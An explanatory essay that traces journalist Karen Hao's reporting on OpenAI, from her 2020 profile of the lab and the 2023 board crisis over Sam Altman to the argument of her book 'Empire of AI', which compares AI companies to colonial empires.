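# Karen Hao on OpenAI, from the 2020 profile to "Empire of AI"

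## What Hao found at OpenAI in 2019 and published in 2020

Karen Hao is an American journalist who writes about artificial intelligence. In 2019, according to the publisher's blurb for her book *Empire of AI*, she thought OpenAI "were the good guys". In February 2020 she published the first long inside profile of the company, which later made ChatGPT, and described a laboratory drifting away from its ideals. By 2025, in *Empire of AI*, she was describing something closer to a colonial empire, whose ideals helped it to expand.

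Before becoming a journalist, Hao took a degree in mechanical engineering at MIT and worked at the first start-up to spin out of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. By 2019 she was covering AI for MIT Technology Review. She told the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that her editor suggested the OpenAI profile, and that she got the assignment because OpenAI was serious enough for a profile but not serious enough for the magazine's senior AI reporter.

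### OpenAI before the visit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Elon Musk, the investor Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever. Brockman and Sutskever wrote the founding statement, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced*. They promised to advance AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a newsletter summary of Hao's profile, the laboratory also committed to sharing its research, code and patents, and Musk, Peter Thiel and other backers pledged $1 billion.

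OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI chose an economic one, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the profile, Hao described AGI as a machine with a person's powers of learning and reasoning. OpenAI also said in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI safely, but Hao described its goal as being the first to build it.

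In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for paragraphs at a time. It held back the full version until November, saying people might misuse it. In March it set up a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

Much of the later argument depends on how OpenAI's for-profit arm worked. OpenAI said that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and that no existing legal form would let it raise that much and keep its mission. So it created a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, everything above the limit would go to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would stay in control. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their stake. TechCrunch calculated that someone who put in $10 million would collect $1 billion before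 the cap applied. Unless OpenAI became enormously valuable, a cap that high would leave its investors in the same position as investors in any other start-up.

In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) published a note he had written the day after the announcement and had shown to few people at the time because "lots of people were yelling". The announcement came in March 2019, before the Microsoft deal and five months before Hao arrived, so people were already arguing about it when she got there. The cap lasted until 2025, when OpenAI restructured again and removed it. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit held a 26% stake after that change and Microsoft held 27%, and that OpenAI had rewritten its mission statement six times in nine annual tax filings, finally dropping every reference to safety.

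Microsoft became OpenAI's "preferred partner" for selling its technology. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* also reported that, under the deal, OpenAI would use only Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft would have no special claim on any AGI that came out of the work.

### Three days in August

Most of the detail about the visit comes from Hao's 2025 book, not her 2020 profile. She arrived at the San Francisco office on 7 August 2019. Brockman, then chief technology officer, greeted her and told her that OpenAI had never given anyone so much access.

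Her first meeting was with Brockman and Sutskever, the chief scientist. She began with a question she thought was easy: why spend billions of dollars on AGI when the same money could do good in many other ways? According to the book, Brockman answered that AGI could help with problems too complex for people to solve, such as climate change and medicine. Hao pressed him on why those problems needed AGI rather than the narrower kinds of AI that already existed, but she did not get an answer that satisfied her.

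Hao's accounts of this scene differ. In the book, Brockman nods vigorously at the question, as if he has answered it before. On a London stage in May 2026, Hao told Cadwalladr that he paused for about 12 seconds, and that this was what first made her suspicious. Both could have happened, but they give opposite impressions of how ready he was. The book is the safer source, since the other account comes from an edited conversation nearly seven years after the event.

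OpenAI restricted Hao's access. She could not go up to the floors where the staff worked, so employees came down to meet her. She learned later that the communications team had warned staff not to talk to her outside the arranged interviews and had given her photograph to the security guard. Hao has acknowledged that many companies treat reporters this way, but she was struck that a nonprofit that had publicly promised transparency was doing it.

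So she kept reporting after the three days ended. She interviewed nearly three dozen people in all: current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the company and outside experts. She also obtained some internal documents. Many of the insiders would speak only anonymously because they had no permission to talk or feared retaliation. Readers therefore cannot check much of the testimony, but the number of interviews and the documents make it hard to attribute her account to one or two people with a grudge.

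### What the profile claimed

Hao's (2020) profile, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, appeared on 17 February 2020, though later accounts sometimes date it to 2019, the year of her visit. It opened with the staff's annual vote on when AGI would arrive. Half of them thought it likely within 15 years, while the field was still debating whether AGI was possible at all.

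Hao's main charge was that OpenAI behaved differently in private from how it presented itself in public. She argued that competition and the need for ever more funding had, over time, eroded its "founding ideals of transparency, openness, and collaboration". MIT Technology Review made the same point in the standfirst of its Japanese edition, writing that the original ideals were gradually slipping away under fierce competition.

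Hao traced OpenAI's secrecy to the rising cost of research at the front of the field. Rivals such as Google's DeepMind had a rich parent company to pay for it, but OpenAI needed investors to keep up. To attract investors and talented staff, it needed a reputation for being ahead, which gave it reasons to promote its results heavily and keep its plans secret. In this account, the laboratory could become secretive without anyone being a hypocrite, because each step made sense to people who believed that it mattered who built AGI.

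Hao gave specific evidence of OpenAI's secrecy. The company had made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and had forbidden them to speak to the press, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*. Hao also reported a secret project to build a system that would use massive computing power to learn from images, text and other data. Her sources called it the culmination of four years' research. A small team had begun work on it, and interns had to stay away from the all-company meeting where the leadership announced it. People familiar with the plan told her that the leadership saw it as the most promising way to AGI. This was an early public sign that OpenAI was about to commit seriously to scaling, which means improving AI mainly through more data and computing power.

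Hao relayed critics' complaint that OpenAI oversold its results, with GPT-2 as the main example. She also described a loyal staff who worked long hours, talked about work through their meals and treated AI research as an identity more than a job. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted the religious language throughout Hao's profile, in which Brockman recites the Charter "like scripture". Employees' pay depends partly on how well they live up to the Charter, which may be a way to enforce conformity or a sign that OpenAI means what it says.

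Hao also reported how little diversity there was among the people deciding what would benefit humanity. She asked Brockman how OpenAI would bring in ethics and other perspectives, and he doubted that anyone could "bake in everything you might possibly need" from the beginning. He was ruling out an attempt to foresee everything at the start and left open what he would do instead, so the quotation doesn't prove, as Inverse thought it did, that he regarded ethics as something to add later. His lack of a ready alternative is more telling, and it fits what Hao took from her first interview with him.

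### What it did not claim

The profile criticized OpenAI's conduct severely but its motives only mildly. Hao judged OpenAI against its own promises, and her use of "erode" implies that it had real ideals to begin with. She did not write that the mission was a cover for making money, or that the worry about unsafe AGI was a pretext. The Next Web wrote in the week of publication that Hao "stops short of dismissing its humanitarian mission". She reported the belief in AGI as a bet that some researchers made and others thought foolish, not as an ideology that needed explaining.

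OpenAI could have answered this criticism by publishing more or by describing itself more accurately.

Hao has since described her findings more harshly. When Cadwalladr asked her in 2026 for the headline finding, she said that OpenAI was not portraying itself truthfully, and that it had created a public story far removed from its actual work to gather public support and capital. The 2020 profile makes the first claim, but the second attributes a purpose where the profile had described a drift under pressure. In the same conversation she called the profile "honestly quite nice to them", which fairly describes its restraint about motives, though not its tone.

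### The responses

Musk responded in three tweets. He wrote that OpenAI should be more open, that he had no control over it and little insight into it, and that his confidence in its research director, Dario Amodei, on safety was "not high". He also wrote that every organisation developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla. Musk was not a neutral observer, having left OpenAI's board in 2018 over a conflict of interest with Tesla's own AI work. His remark about Amodei did not follow from the article either, since Inverse found Hao's portrayal of Amodei's intentions somewhat favourable. Amodei left OpenAI later that year, as OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December, and then co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

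The profile also reached readers who shared OpenAI's worries about AGI. Someone posted it on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of whom work on the risks of AI. The poster remarked that the article painted "a rather shady image" of OpenAI, and a short argument followed.

Several commenters were angry. One agreed with Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association for AI research and a past critic of OpenAI, who said the profile had the tone of a hit piece "but without an actual hit", meaning that it revealed nothing to justify the tone. Another thought that Hao had decided to stab OpenAI in the back, had found no weak points and had gone ahead anyway. This person wrote that the only response needed was not to trust her in future. A third wanted people to say openly that she had been uncharitable,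 both to warn others and to make journalists lose some access for writing this way.

The most careful comment came from someone who agreed that the tone was harsher than the content but complained that most replies ignored the article's two strong points. The first was that the name OpenAI leads people to expect openness, whatever one thinks of openness in AI research, and few of them will have read the Charter, which warned that safety concerns would reduce what OpenAI published. The second was that OpenAI hyped its work. The commenter supported the decision to hold GPT-2 back but thought that OpenAI had announced it with an air of "too dangerous and powerful to release", and that the resulting ridicule had weakened its authority on safety. The commenter also cited the Microsoft announcement, in which OpenAI described a computing platform "which will scale to AGI", without writing "we hope"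 or "attempt".

Someone replied that people make the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM's medical AI and self-driving cars, but granted that it could still be true of OpenAI. Another reader worried about the culture Hao had described because people who make their work their identity tend to burn out, and thought effective altruists were especially prone to this. One participant guessed that an editor might have sharpened the headline and tone, and asked the others to stay civil, partly because a small community gains nothing by making enemies of journalists.

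The thread had only ten comments, so it does not show what effective altruists in general thought. But nobody in it pointed to a factual error. Commenters disagreed about whether the facts justified the tone, and whether secrecy is a fault at all in a laboratory that believes it is handling something dangerous. Hao had counted secrecy against OpenAI because OpenAI had promised openness. Someone who thinks that powerful AI should not circulate freely could accept every fact in the profile and consider the secrecy prudent.

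Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff about the profile in an email that Hao later obtained and described in her book. He called it a fair criticism that the public's idea of OpenAI and the reality had diverged, and he proposed to address this through better messaging, not changes in how the laboratory worked. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue. If her account of the email is right, it is the best support the profile has received, because the head of the company conceded its main observation to his employees within days. In 2026 she paraphrased the email more loosely, adding that he was worried about fundraising and did not want to draw more attention to her story with a public fight.

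OpenAI then stopped talking to her for three years, as The Nation (2025) confirms. Hao told Cadwalladr that the silence alarmed her at first. She was early in her career and wondered whether she had misunderstood a reporter's job. Her mentors told her that when a company closes one door, another is always open, and she learned to cover OpenAI without its help.

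## How her reporting widened between 2020 and 2025

In 2021 Hao reported on Facebook much as she had on OpenAI, describing a company that professed one thing and did another. She spent nine months investigating its "Responsible AI" team. According to an entry about her on the website Prometheus Root, she argued that Facebook had quietly moved the team onto work that protected the company's growth, and away from the misinformation and polarization that its algorithms were amplifying. In her next big project, she examined who supplies AI companies with data and labour, and what those people get in return.

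### The "AI Colonialism" series

MIT Technology Review published the series in April 2022 as an introduction and four reported stories. On the day it began, Hao (2022) wrote on Twitter that two years earlier she had discovered scholarship arguing that AI was creating a new colonial world order, and that the idea had "haunted" her and pushed her to investigate. That puts the discovery within a few months of the OpenAI profile. So the comparison with empire, which later gave her book its title, came from academics.

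She explained the comparison in the introduction, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (MIT Technology Review, 2022). On her honeymoon in Spain, she was reading *The Costs of Connection*, one of the books that first proposed "data colonialism". In Barcelona she saw a mansion that a Spanish family had built with profits from Puerto Rican sugar. She wrote that Puerto Rico still struggles to feed itself because its best land grew cash crops for Spanish merchants for so long. She saw a parallel with the AI industry, where wealth also accumulates far from the people who suffer for it.

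In Hao's account, AI companies share with the old empires a desire for profit that drives them to keep expanding. More users bring more data, and low-paid workers in insecure jobs, often in poor countries, prepare that data. But AI companies do not conquer land or run on mass slavery, and Hao wrote that it would diminish past traumas to say that the industry was repeating colonial violence. She mentioned OpenAI once in the introduction, where she listed its promise to distribute AI's benefits broadly alongside similar slogans from Google and Facebook.

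Two of the stories are about harm and two about resistance. In Venezuela, Hao reported on people who labelled data for AI companies during the country's economic collapse. *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (Pulitzer Center, 2022) describes one of them, Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who signed up with the labelling platform Appen while still a student. In Indonesia, ride-hailing drivers were organising against the algorithms that managed them, and in New Zealand a Māori couple were using their community's data to revive its language.

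Hao wrote Pulitzer Center's *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022) with Heidi Swart, a reporter based in South Africa. Most of it concerns Vumacam, a company that had put up more than 6,600 cameras, over 5,000 of them in Johannesburg. Private security firms rent the feeds. Software learns what is normal for each camera from 100 hours of footage and flags anything else. Hao and Swart watched an operator dismiss alerts about a man running and a woman texting in a hallway. The system also reads licence plates, and a security firm can add any plate to its private watch list without anyone checking the reason. Mostly white customers pay for the surveillance of mostly Black people, who have no say in it. Michael Kwet, a researcher at Yale Law School, compared the cameras to the passbooks the apartheid government used to control where Black people could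 go.

Vumacam told the reporters that it did not use facial recognition and thought no version of it was reliable enough. The facial recognition in the story belongs to NEC XON, the South African arm of a large supplier of the technology. In 2016, NEC XON collected student protesters' faces from WhatsApp and social media and compared them with university ID photographs. An NEC XON executive confirmed this and said the aim was to find out whether the protesters were students and to prevent damage to university property. This is the best evidence in the story because the company admits what it did and disputes only how it should be judged.

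The case partly fits the colonial comparison. The anomaly-detection software began as a product for the Australian military, and a sales engineer for the Swedish camera maker Axis told the reporters that companies often tested their technology in South Africa. But Vumacam is a South African company, and it grew out of a local security industry that already employed about three times as many guards as the police had staff. Its customers were afraid of crime, with good reason (Swart had her phone stolen a few days before one of the interviews). A reader could accept everything Hao and Swart report here and conclude that the story is about inequality inside South Africa, which foreign technology made worse.

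### The workers who read what ChatGPT would not write

Hao left MIT Technology Review for The Wall Street Journal and moved to Hong Kong to cover the Chinese technology industry. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, she told Hendrix (2023) in *The Saga at OpenAI*, an interview for the website Tech Policy Press. She ended up covering both subjects, then left the Journal to write a book about AI full-time.

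Before that she went to Kenya, and she described what she found there in a July 2023 podcast episode from The Wall Street Journal, *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT*. OpenAI needed a filter to stop its models from producing text such as descriptions of child abuse or instructions for suicide. To train the filter, it needed people to read such texts and sort them into categories. It hired Sama, an American outsourcing company, and about 50 of Sama's workers in Kenya began the work in November 2021. OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, some from the worst parts of the internet and others generated by AI systems. The passages grew from a sentence or two to five or six paragraphs, and a worker might read hundreds in a day.

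OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for these workers' labour, and Sama paid the workers between about $1.50 and $3.75 an hour, or 12% to 30% of the fee. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had not known the share was so small. Sama replied that the fee also covered infrastructure and other costs, and that it had set wages by a recognised formula for a living wage. Neither company disputed the figures.

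Mophat Okinyi worked on the team that read sexual content, much of it about children. He told Hao that he began to keep his distance from his young stepdaughter because the texts came back to him when he saw her. He never told his wife what the job was. One evening she asked him to bring home fish for dinner, and when he arrived with three pieces, she had left with the child. A colleague who read violent texts had nightmares and asked his brother to stay with him at night. Sama provided counselling, which Okinyi found useless because the counsellors asked how his day had been. Sama's leaders said they had been unaware of the psychological effects. Okinyi gave a similar account in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, adding that he had insomnia and panic attacks. Neither interview can prove that the work alone broke up his marriage, though it plausibly contributed.

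Sama ended the contract after five months instead of twelve because of a dispute with OpenAI over a related project. Okinyi and others later started a union and petitioned Kenya's parliament to regulate the industry. The union had more than 150 members at several companies by July 2023.

This story matters more to Hao's development than the South African one because it connected the subject of her series to the company she had profiled. It also complicated the word "safety". The filter was a successful safety measure. Hao said on the podcast that ChatGPT could become so popular partly because it was "largely not spewing really awful things", at least in English. The filter worked less well in Swahili, which many of the Kenyan workers speak. Okinyi said he was proud of having helped, and asked whether what he gave was worth what he got back.

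### "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI"

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Microsoft then offered to hire him, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him, and by 22 November he was chief executive again.

Hao and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic on 19 November, during the crisis. They had interviewed ten current and former employees, and Hao could draw on research she had already done for the book. They traced the crisis back a year, to the release of ChatGPT. Its success convinced one group at OpenAI that the company should launch more products quickly. Another group, which feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, saw 100 million people using ChatGPT in unplanned and sometimes abusive ways and took this as proof that the company needed to slow down. When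 OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later, many on the team responsible for keeping models under control thought it had been rushed. Altman and Brockman pushed for more commercial products, while Sutskever worried about whether the company was still serving its mission.

The programmer Simon Willison (2023) called the article outstanding and thought it strongly supported the theory that Altman had lost his job in a conflict between speed and caution. Emmett Shear, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive, denied this almost at once. In a statement that the journalist Max Read reproduced in his newsletter, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". When Hendrix asked Hao on 22 November whether anyone knew why the board had acted, she answered that "we have no idea, absolutely no idea". She did not even know whether Sutskever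 had led the move or only delivered the message. She and Warzel had explained why OpenAI was ready to split, but had not found out what the board objected to.

In the same interview Hao still gave OpenAI's founders credit for their intentions. She said they had founded it "with a particular resistance towards the tech industry" because they believed someone should develop AI without a tie to profit. In her account, much as in her 2020 profile, the cost of their research then drove them to investors. By May 2025 she was explaining the decision to start as a nonprofit differently. She told Democracy Now! that Altman chose that form because he was late to the field and could not compete with Google on capital.

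By 2023, her idea of the remedy had changed. She told Hendrix that it hardly mattered whether Altman stayed or went, because either way a tiny group was deciding behind closed doors while almost everyone else on Earth watched from the sidelines. She was also uneasy about President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the month before. She liked its provisions on discrimination and testing but thought that officials had "stapled" on measures driven by fears of human extinction, which she took as a sign that they had relied too heavily on advice from the AI companies, especially OpenAI. Someone in Washington had told her the week before that officials always talk to the companies and then have to work out whom else to ask. She said that the companies' views get amplified as each group of officials does this. That may explain how the companies gained influence over the order, but it does not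 show that the fears of extinction came from them, and many people outside the companies held those fears too.

Hao kept writing for The Atlantic while she worked on the book. She spent a year reporting on the water and electricity that data centres consume, and visited a Microsoft site in the Arizona desert.

### What the book added about the firing

By 2025 Hao had much better sources on the events of November 2023. In May The Atlantic ran an adaptation from *Empire of AI*, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length. According to the adaptation, Sutskever thought Altman's behaviour was making sound decisions about safety impossible and slowing down research. The complaint about research fits badly with the idea of a cautious camp fighting a fast one. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to reach AGI and doubted it could under Altman. Hao writes that he struck colleagues as both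 "boomer and doomer", her words for people who expect AGI to bring something close to utopia and people who fear it could end humanity.

He told three board members that Altman was the wrong person to have "the finger on the button for AGI". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told staff she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", as Fortune (2025) reported from Hao's work. The board members had already found out for themselves that Altman had not been open with them on several matters, including a breach of the company's procedure for reviewing new models before release.

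Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal investigated the same events separately, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises her more specific findings. Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved one. He did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The board was also surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund, though he said he gained nothing from it. Murati, Sutskever and the board member Helen Toner began keeping a record, and on 16 November the board voted to fire him.

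This explains Shear's denial. The board fired Altman because its members had stopped believing what he told them, some of which concerned safety, and not over whether to release a particular product. The conflict described in the 2023 article was real, but by 2025 Hao's account centred on trust.

In the book's chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), Hao explains why safety-minded staff judged Altman so harshly. Dario Amodei and the others who left to found Anthropic had complained that Altman told people whatever would win their agreement, and that they discovered the misdirection too late. In most companies that would be an ordinary failing in a boss, but someone who thinks AGI could devastate civilisation will see it as a danger to everyone. Many of these people also felt that Altman had taken their work and turned it against its purpose, since several of the techniques behind ChatGPT had begun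 as safety projects.

The board's plan failed within days. Its members would not explain themselves clearly, and employees feared that the company would collapse. Some also feared losing the chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. Sutskever began pleading with the other board members to reconsider. In *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) concluded from the book that he and Murati had moved too slowly and failed to win over other key executives. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI within a year.

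The bunker in that headline comes from a meeting in the summer of 2023. Sutskever was talking to new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", when one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. He said that OpenAI would definitely build one before releasing AGI, because governments would want the technology badly and its core scientists would need protection. Going in would be optional. One researcher who was in the room described this exchange to Hao, and two other people told her that Sutskever often mentioned a bunker. He very probably said something like this more than once. It is much less clear whether he had a plan, as the headline says, or a habit of talking this way. Neither he nor OpenAI responded when Fortune asked.

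### Who talked to her

Counts of the book's sources vary because some writers count interviews and others count people. Hao conducted more than 300 interviews with around 260 people, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*. More than 90 of those people were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, according to The Nation, and PPC Land reports over 150 interviews with OpenAI people. She must have interviewed many of the insiders more than once, while most of the others spoke to her once. She also had many messages and documents.

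OpenAI invited her to its offices while she was working on the book, then withdrew the invitation and did not cooperate. The book blogger Mal Warwick writes that executives barred her from the premises.

Hao had ninety insiders as sources, nine times as many as she and Warzel had in 2023. With that many people, and documents to check their accounts against, a reporter can establish the order of events, who complained to whom, and what people wrote at the time. She can also catch a source who lies about a meeting that five others attended.

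Motives are harder to establish. Much of the book's account of Sutskever's state of mind comes from people "familiar with his thinking", who may have misunderstood him. Unhappy former employees also have more reason to talk than contented current ones, and extra interviews do not correct for that if the contented ones stay silent. OpenAI's refusal to cooperate made this worse by leaving Hao with less of Altman's side of the story, including any reasons he might have given for what he told the board.

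## The book's argument about empire and belief in AGI

Hao told The Intercept (2026) that she originally wanted to write about the similarities between the AI industry and colonialism. She decided that she could only explain them through OpenAI, the company whose choices had shaped the AI most people know. The story of Altman and his board is therefore part of a larger argument. Hao argues that AI companies behave like empires because OpenAI chose an extremely costly way of building AI, and because belief in AGI makes the cost seem justified.

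### Four parallels with empire

Empires take resources that are not their own. Hao's example is the photographs that people put in Flickr albums, never guessing that companies would use them to train image generators. She makes the same complaint about writers' work. (The Intercept was suing OpenAI over copyright when it interviewed her.) Empires also exploit labour, and her examples are the data workers she had met in Kenya and Venezuela.

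Hao argues that the companies also control knowledge. Most AI researchers now work for them or depend on their money, which in her view has shifted the whole field towards the companies' plans. She accuses the companies of censoring inconvenient results. The best-known case is that of Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

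Finally, empires tell a moral story in which a good empire has to beat an evil one. OpenAI first cast Google as the evil empire, and Silicon Valley now casts China in that role. In 2025 OpenAI offered to install its hardware and software in other countries as a foundation for democratic AI, to keep China from installing authoritarian AI. Hao answered, in Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), that there was nothing democratic about companies that never ask the public what data to use or where to build. She said Meta entered New Mexico under the name Greater Kudu LLC and revealed itself only when residents could no longer stop its data centre.

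For Hao, AI companies are imperial because of their moral story. Much of the mining and clothing industries also takes resources and underpays workers. She told The Intercept that colonialism is "the fusion of capital and ideology", and that nobody can understand the industry through money alone. Her comparison with empire therefore depends more on her account of belief in AGI than on wages or water use.

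Hao sometimes stretches the empire analogy. *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* (Bellan, 2025) quotes her saying that OpenAI had "already grown more powerful than pretty much any nation state in the world". OpenAI cannot tax people, conscript them or make laws, and by Hao's own account Altman courted President Trump partly for protection from Musk. Her comparison with the British East India Company works better. The Crown backed that private company for its own purposes and eventually took it over, and Hao told Big Think that she saw the Trump administration supporting AI companies in the same spirit.

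### Scaling as a choice

OpenAI had to catch up with Google. Hao told Bellan that if AGI is a winner-take-all race, then speed matters more than efficiency, safety or exploratory research. The quickest method was scaling, which she calls "the intellectually cheap thing".

The book's account of GPT-3, the model OpenAI built after GPT-2, shows people making this choice. At the time, researchers counted a model as large if it trained on a few dozen chips. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand, and Dario Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued for growing the models gradually. But the leadership supported him. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted the biggest bet available.

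It also suited Altman's talent for raising money. According to the book, Bill Gates was the last holdout against Microsoft's first investment, unimpressed by OpenAI's work on video games and robots. He wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 a few researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without a clear use. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT succeeded.

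This is good evidence that scaling was not inevitable in 2019, but weaker evidence for Hao's 2026 claim that the scale is "totally technically unnecessary". Her main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese model from early 2025. In a broadcast transcribed in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said that it matched American models with about a hundredth of the computing power and cost around $6 million to train. That sum covered the final training run but not the research before it. A company that learns to train a model more cheaply can also spend the savings on a bigger one, so efficiency does not remove the reason to scale.

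### A goal that changes with the audience

Scientists have no agreed account of human intelligence, so they have no agreed test of when a machine has matched it. Hao argues that this leaves OpenAI free to define AGI as it likes. To consumers, she told The Intercept, Altman describes a wonderful digital assistant. To Congress he describes a cure for cancer and an end to poverty. In its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could bring in $100 billion. (Hao said revenue; The Information, which broke the story, reported profits.)

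Hao opens the book with a line Altman quoted on his blog in 2013, that "the most successful people build religions". He added that building a company seemed to be the best way to build a religion. Hao interprets OpenAI's nonprofit mission in similar terms, as a higher purpose that could attract talent and goodwill.

Other critics make the same complaint about the definition of AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025) wrote in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions vary mainly to suit the finances of whoever is trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. They noted that Mark Zuckerberg, who is also pursuing AGI, says he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.

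Some of Hao's examples are weaker than they seem. A machine that outperformed people at most work could plausibly provide both an assistant and a cure for cancer, so Altman can promise each without changing the definition of AGI. The Microsoft agreement is a stronger example because Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's technology was to end at AGI, which made ownership depend on the definition.

### Boomers, doomers and the founding of Anthropic

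Hao at first thought the talk of AI bringing utopia or extinction was rhetoric that companies used to gather power, but her reporting changed her mind. She told Big Think that she had met people whose voices trembled as they described AI going rogue within a couple of years and killing their families. She now thinks that people who began by making myths about AI came to believe them.

Hao describes the boomers and the doomers as factions of one belief system. Both think AGI is possible and coming soon, and both conclude that they should control it. She has said the idea that AGI can be built is "purely based on belief". When she asked one boomer how AGI would feed people who had no food, he asked whether she meant "the floor" and said he was not really sure. He thought it might help the middle class. When she pressed him, he suggested cash payouts but could not say who would fund them. Boomers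 and doomers each told her that Altman was one of them.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna hold a similar view. In a KQED interview about their book, *The AI Con*, they called AI's boosters and doomers flip sides of the same coin.

Anthropic is Hao's main case. In the book, Amodei recognised that larger language models could make the dangers OpenAI had warned about worse. He concluded that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and hold back the release to allow time to make the models safe. Altman agreed to the scaling, but GPT-3 went on sale in 2020. Amodei and his allies, who felt Altman had misled them, began planning their own company. They thought they were "on a clock," as one of them told Hao, because each generation of models would cost more to train than the last.

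Anthropic's founders described the split as a disagreement about safety. Hao agrees but says it was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. She writes that Anthropic went on to chase scale and keep secrets much as OpenAI had, "varying only in style but not in substance". Amodei has emphasized character, saying in an interview quoted by The Decoder that working for a leader whose motives are not sincere means contributing to "something bad". Hao groups him with the doomers, but in the same interview he dismissed as "gobbledegook" their claim that one can prove AI can never be safe.

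Hao places herself in a third space, which she calls AI accountability. It focuses on the power companies have now and the harm they have already done, including pollution, the cost of living and an unstable economy. She told Big Think that she welcomes the doomers' recent interest in these problems, but tells them that as long as they fixate on extinction, they undermine accountability work and give the companies an excuse for tight control. She says some of them admit to her that they set out to slow AI down but sped it up.

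### Bicycles and rockets

Hao says she objects to scale at all costs, not to AI itself. She told The Intercept that "AI" is as broad a term as "transportation", which covers everything from bicycles to rockets, and that the industry advertises the benefits of bicycles while building rockets.

Hao's favourite example of a "bicycle", her term for a small AI system built for a specific task, comes from Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station in New Zealand that she had visited for her colonialism series. The station wanted learners to read along with its large archive of recordings and click on unfamiliar words, but few living speakers knew the language well enough to transcribe the audio. It first asked its community whether it wanted an AI tool at all. When people said yes, the station explained how it would use and protect their recordings, then asked for donations. Within days it collected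 a couple of hundred hours of speech, enough to train a working speech recogniser.

Hao wants many more small, single-task systems like this for problems such as fitting renewable energy into the grid. In August 2026 she told the Indian magazine The Caravan that "the only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local" (Mahale, *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability*). She also prefers tools that help doctors and teachers to tools that replace them.

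The Māori project is an answer to the question Hao asked Brockman in 2019, why anyone needs AGI when narrower AI can do so much good. It does not show that narrow systems can do everything general ones do. Her other favourite example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also complicates her argument because it came from Google DeepMind, a laboratory founded to pursue AGI and funded by one of the companies she calls empires.

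### Whom the claim fits

People who believe in AGI can still disagree about what to do about it. Boomers want it quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Hao calls "squarely doomer rhetoric", want nobody to build a superintelligence. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* summarizes their case as saying that extinction is the default outcome and "our only hope is not to try". They are not asking to control the technology themselves. People worried about AI also don't all share the same beliefs. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, wanted to answer their critics but complained that they could find no standard argument to answer.

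Hao's best reply, which she gave to Big Think, is that whatever the two camps want, their stories make AI look inevitable and all-powerful, and suggest that a tiny group deserves to control it. Yudkowsky's warnings can therefore help OpenAI even if he is entirely sincere.

Altman's Senate testimony offers some evidence for this. When he first testified, in 2023, senators asked about jobs, the environment and copyright. By Hao's account, he steered them towards rogue AI systems that did not exist yet. Two years later he returned and asked for light regulation so that America could beat China. He gave up the talk of danger easily, which suggests that OpenAI's growth never depended on it.

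The functional claim fits safety-minded lab founders well. Anyone who believes that a dangerous technology is coming, and that careful people should develop it first, has a reason to build it and keep it from everyone else. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google, as Amodei did about Altman.

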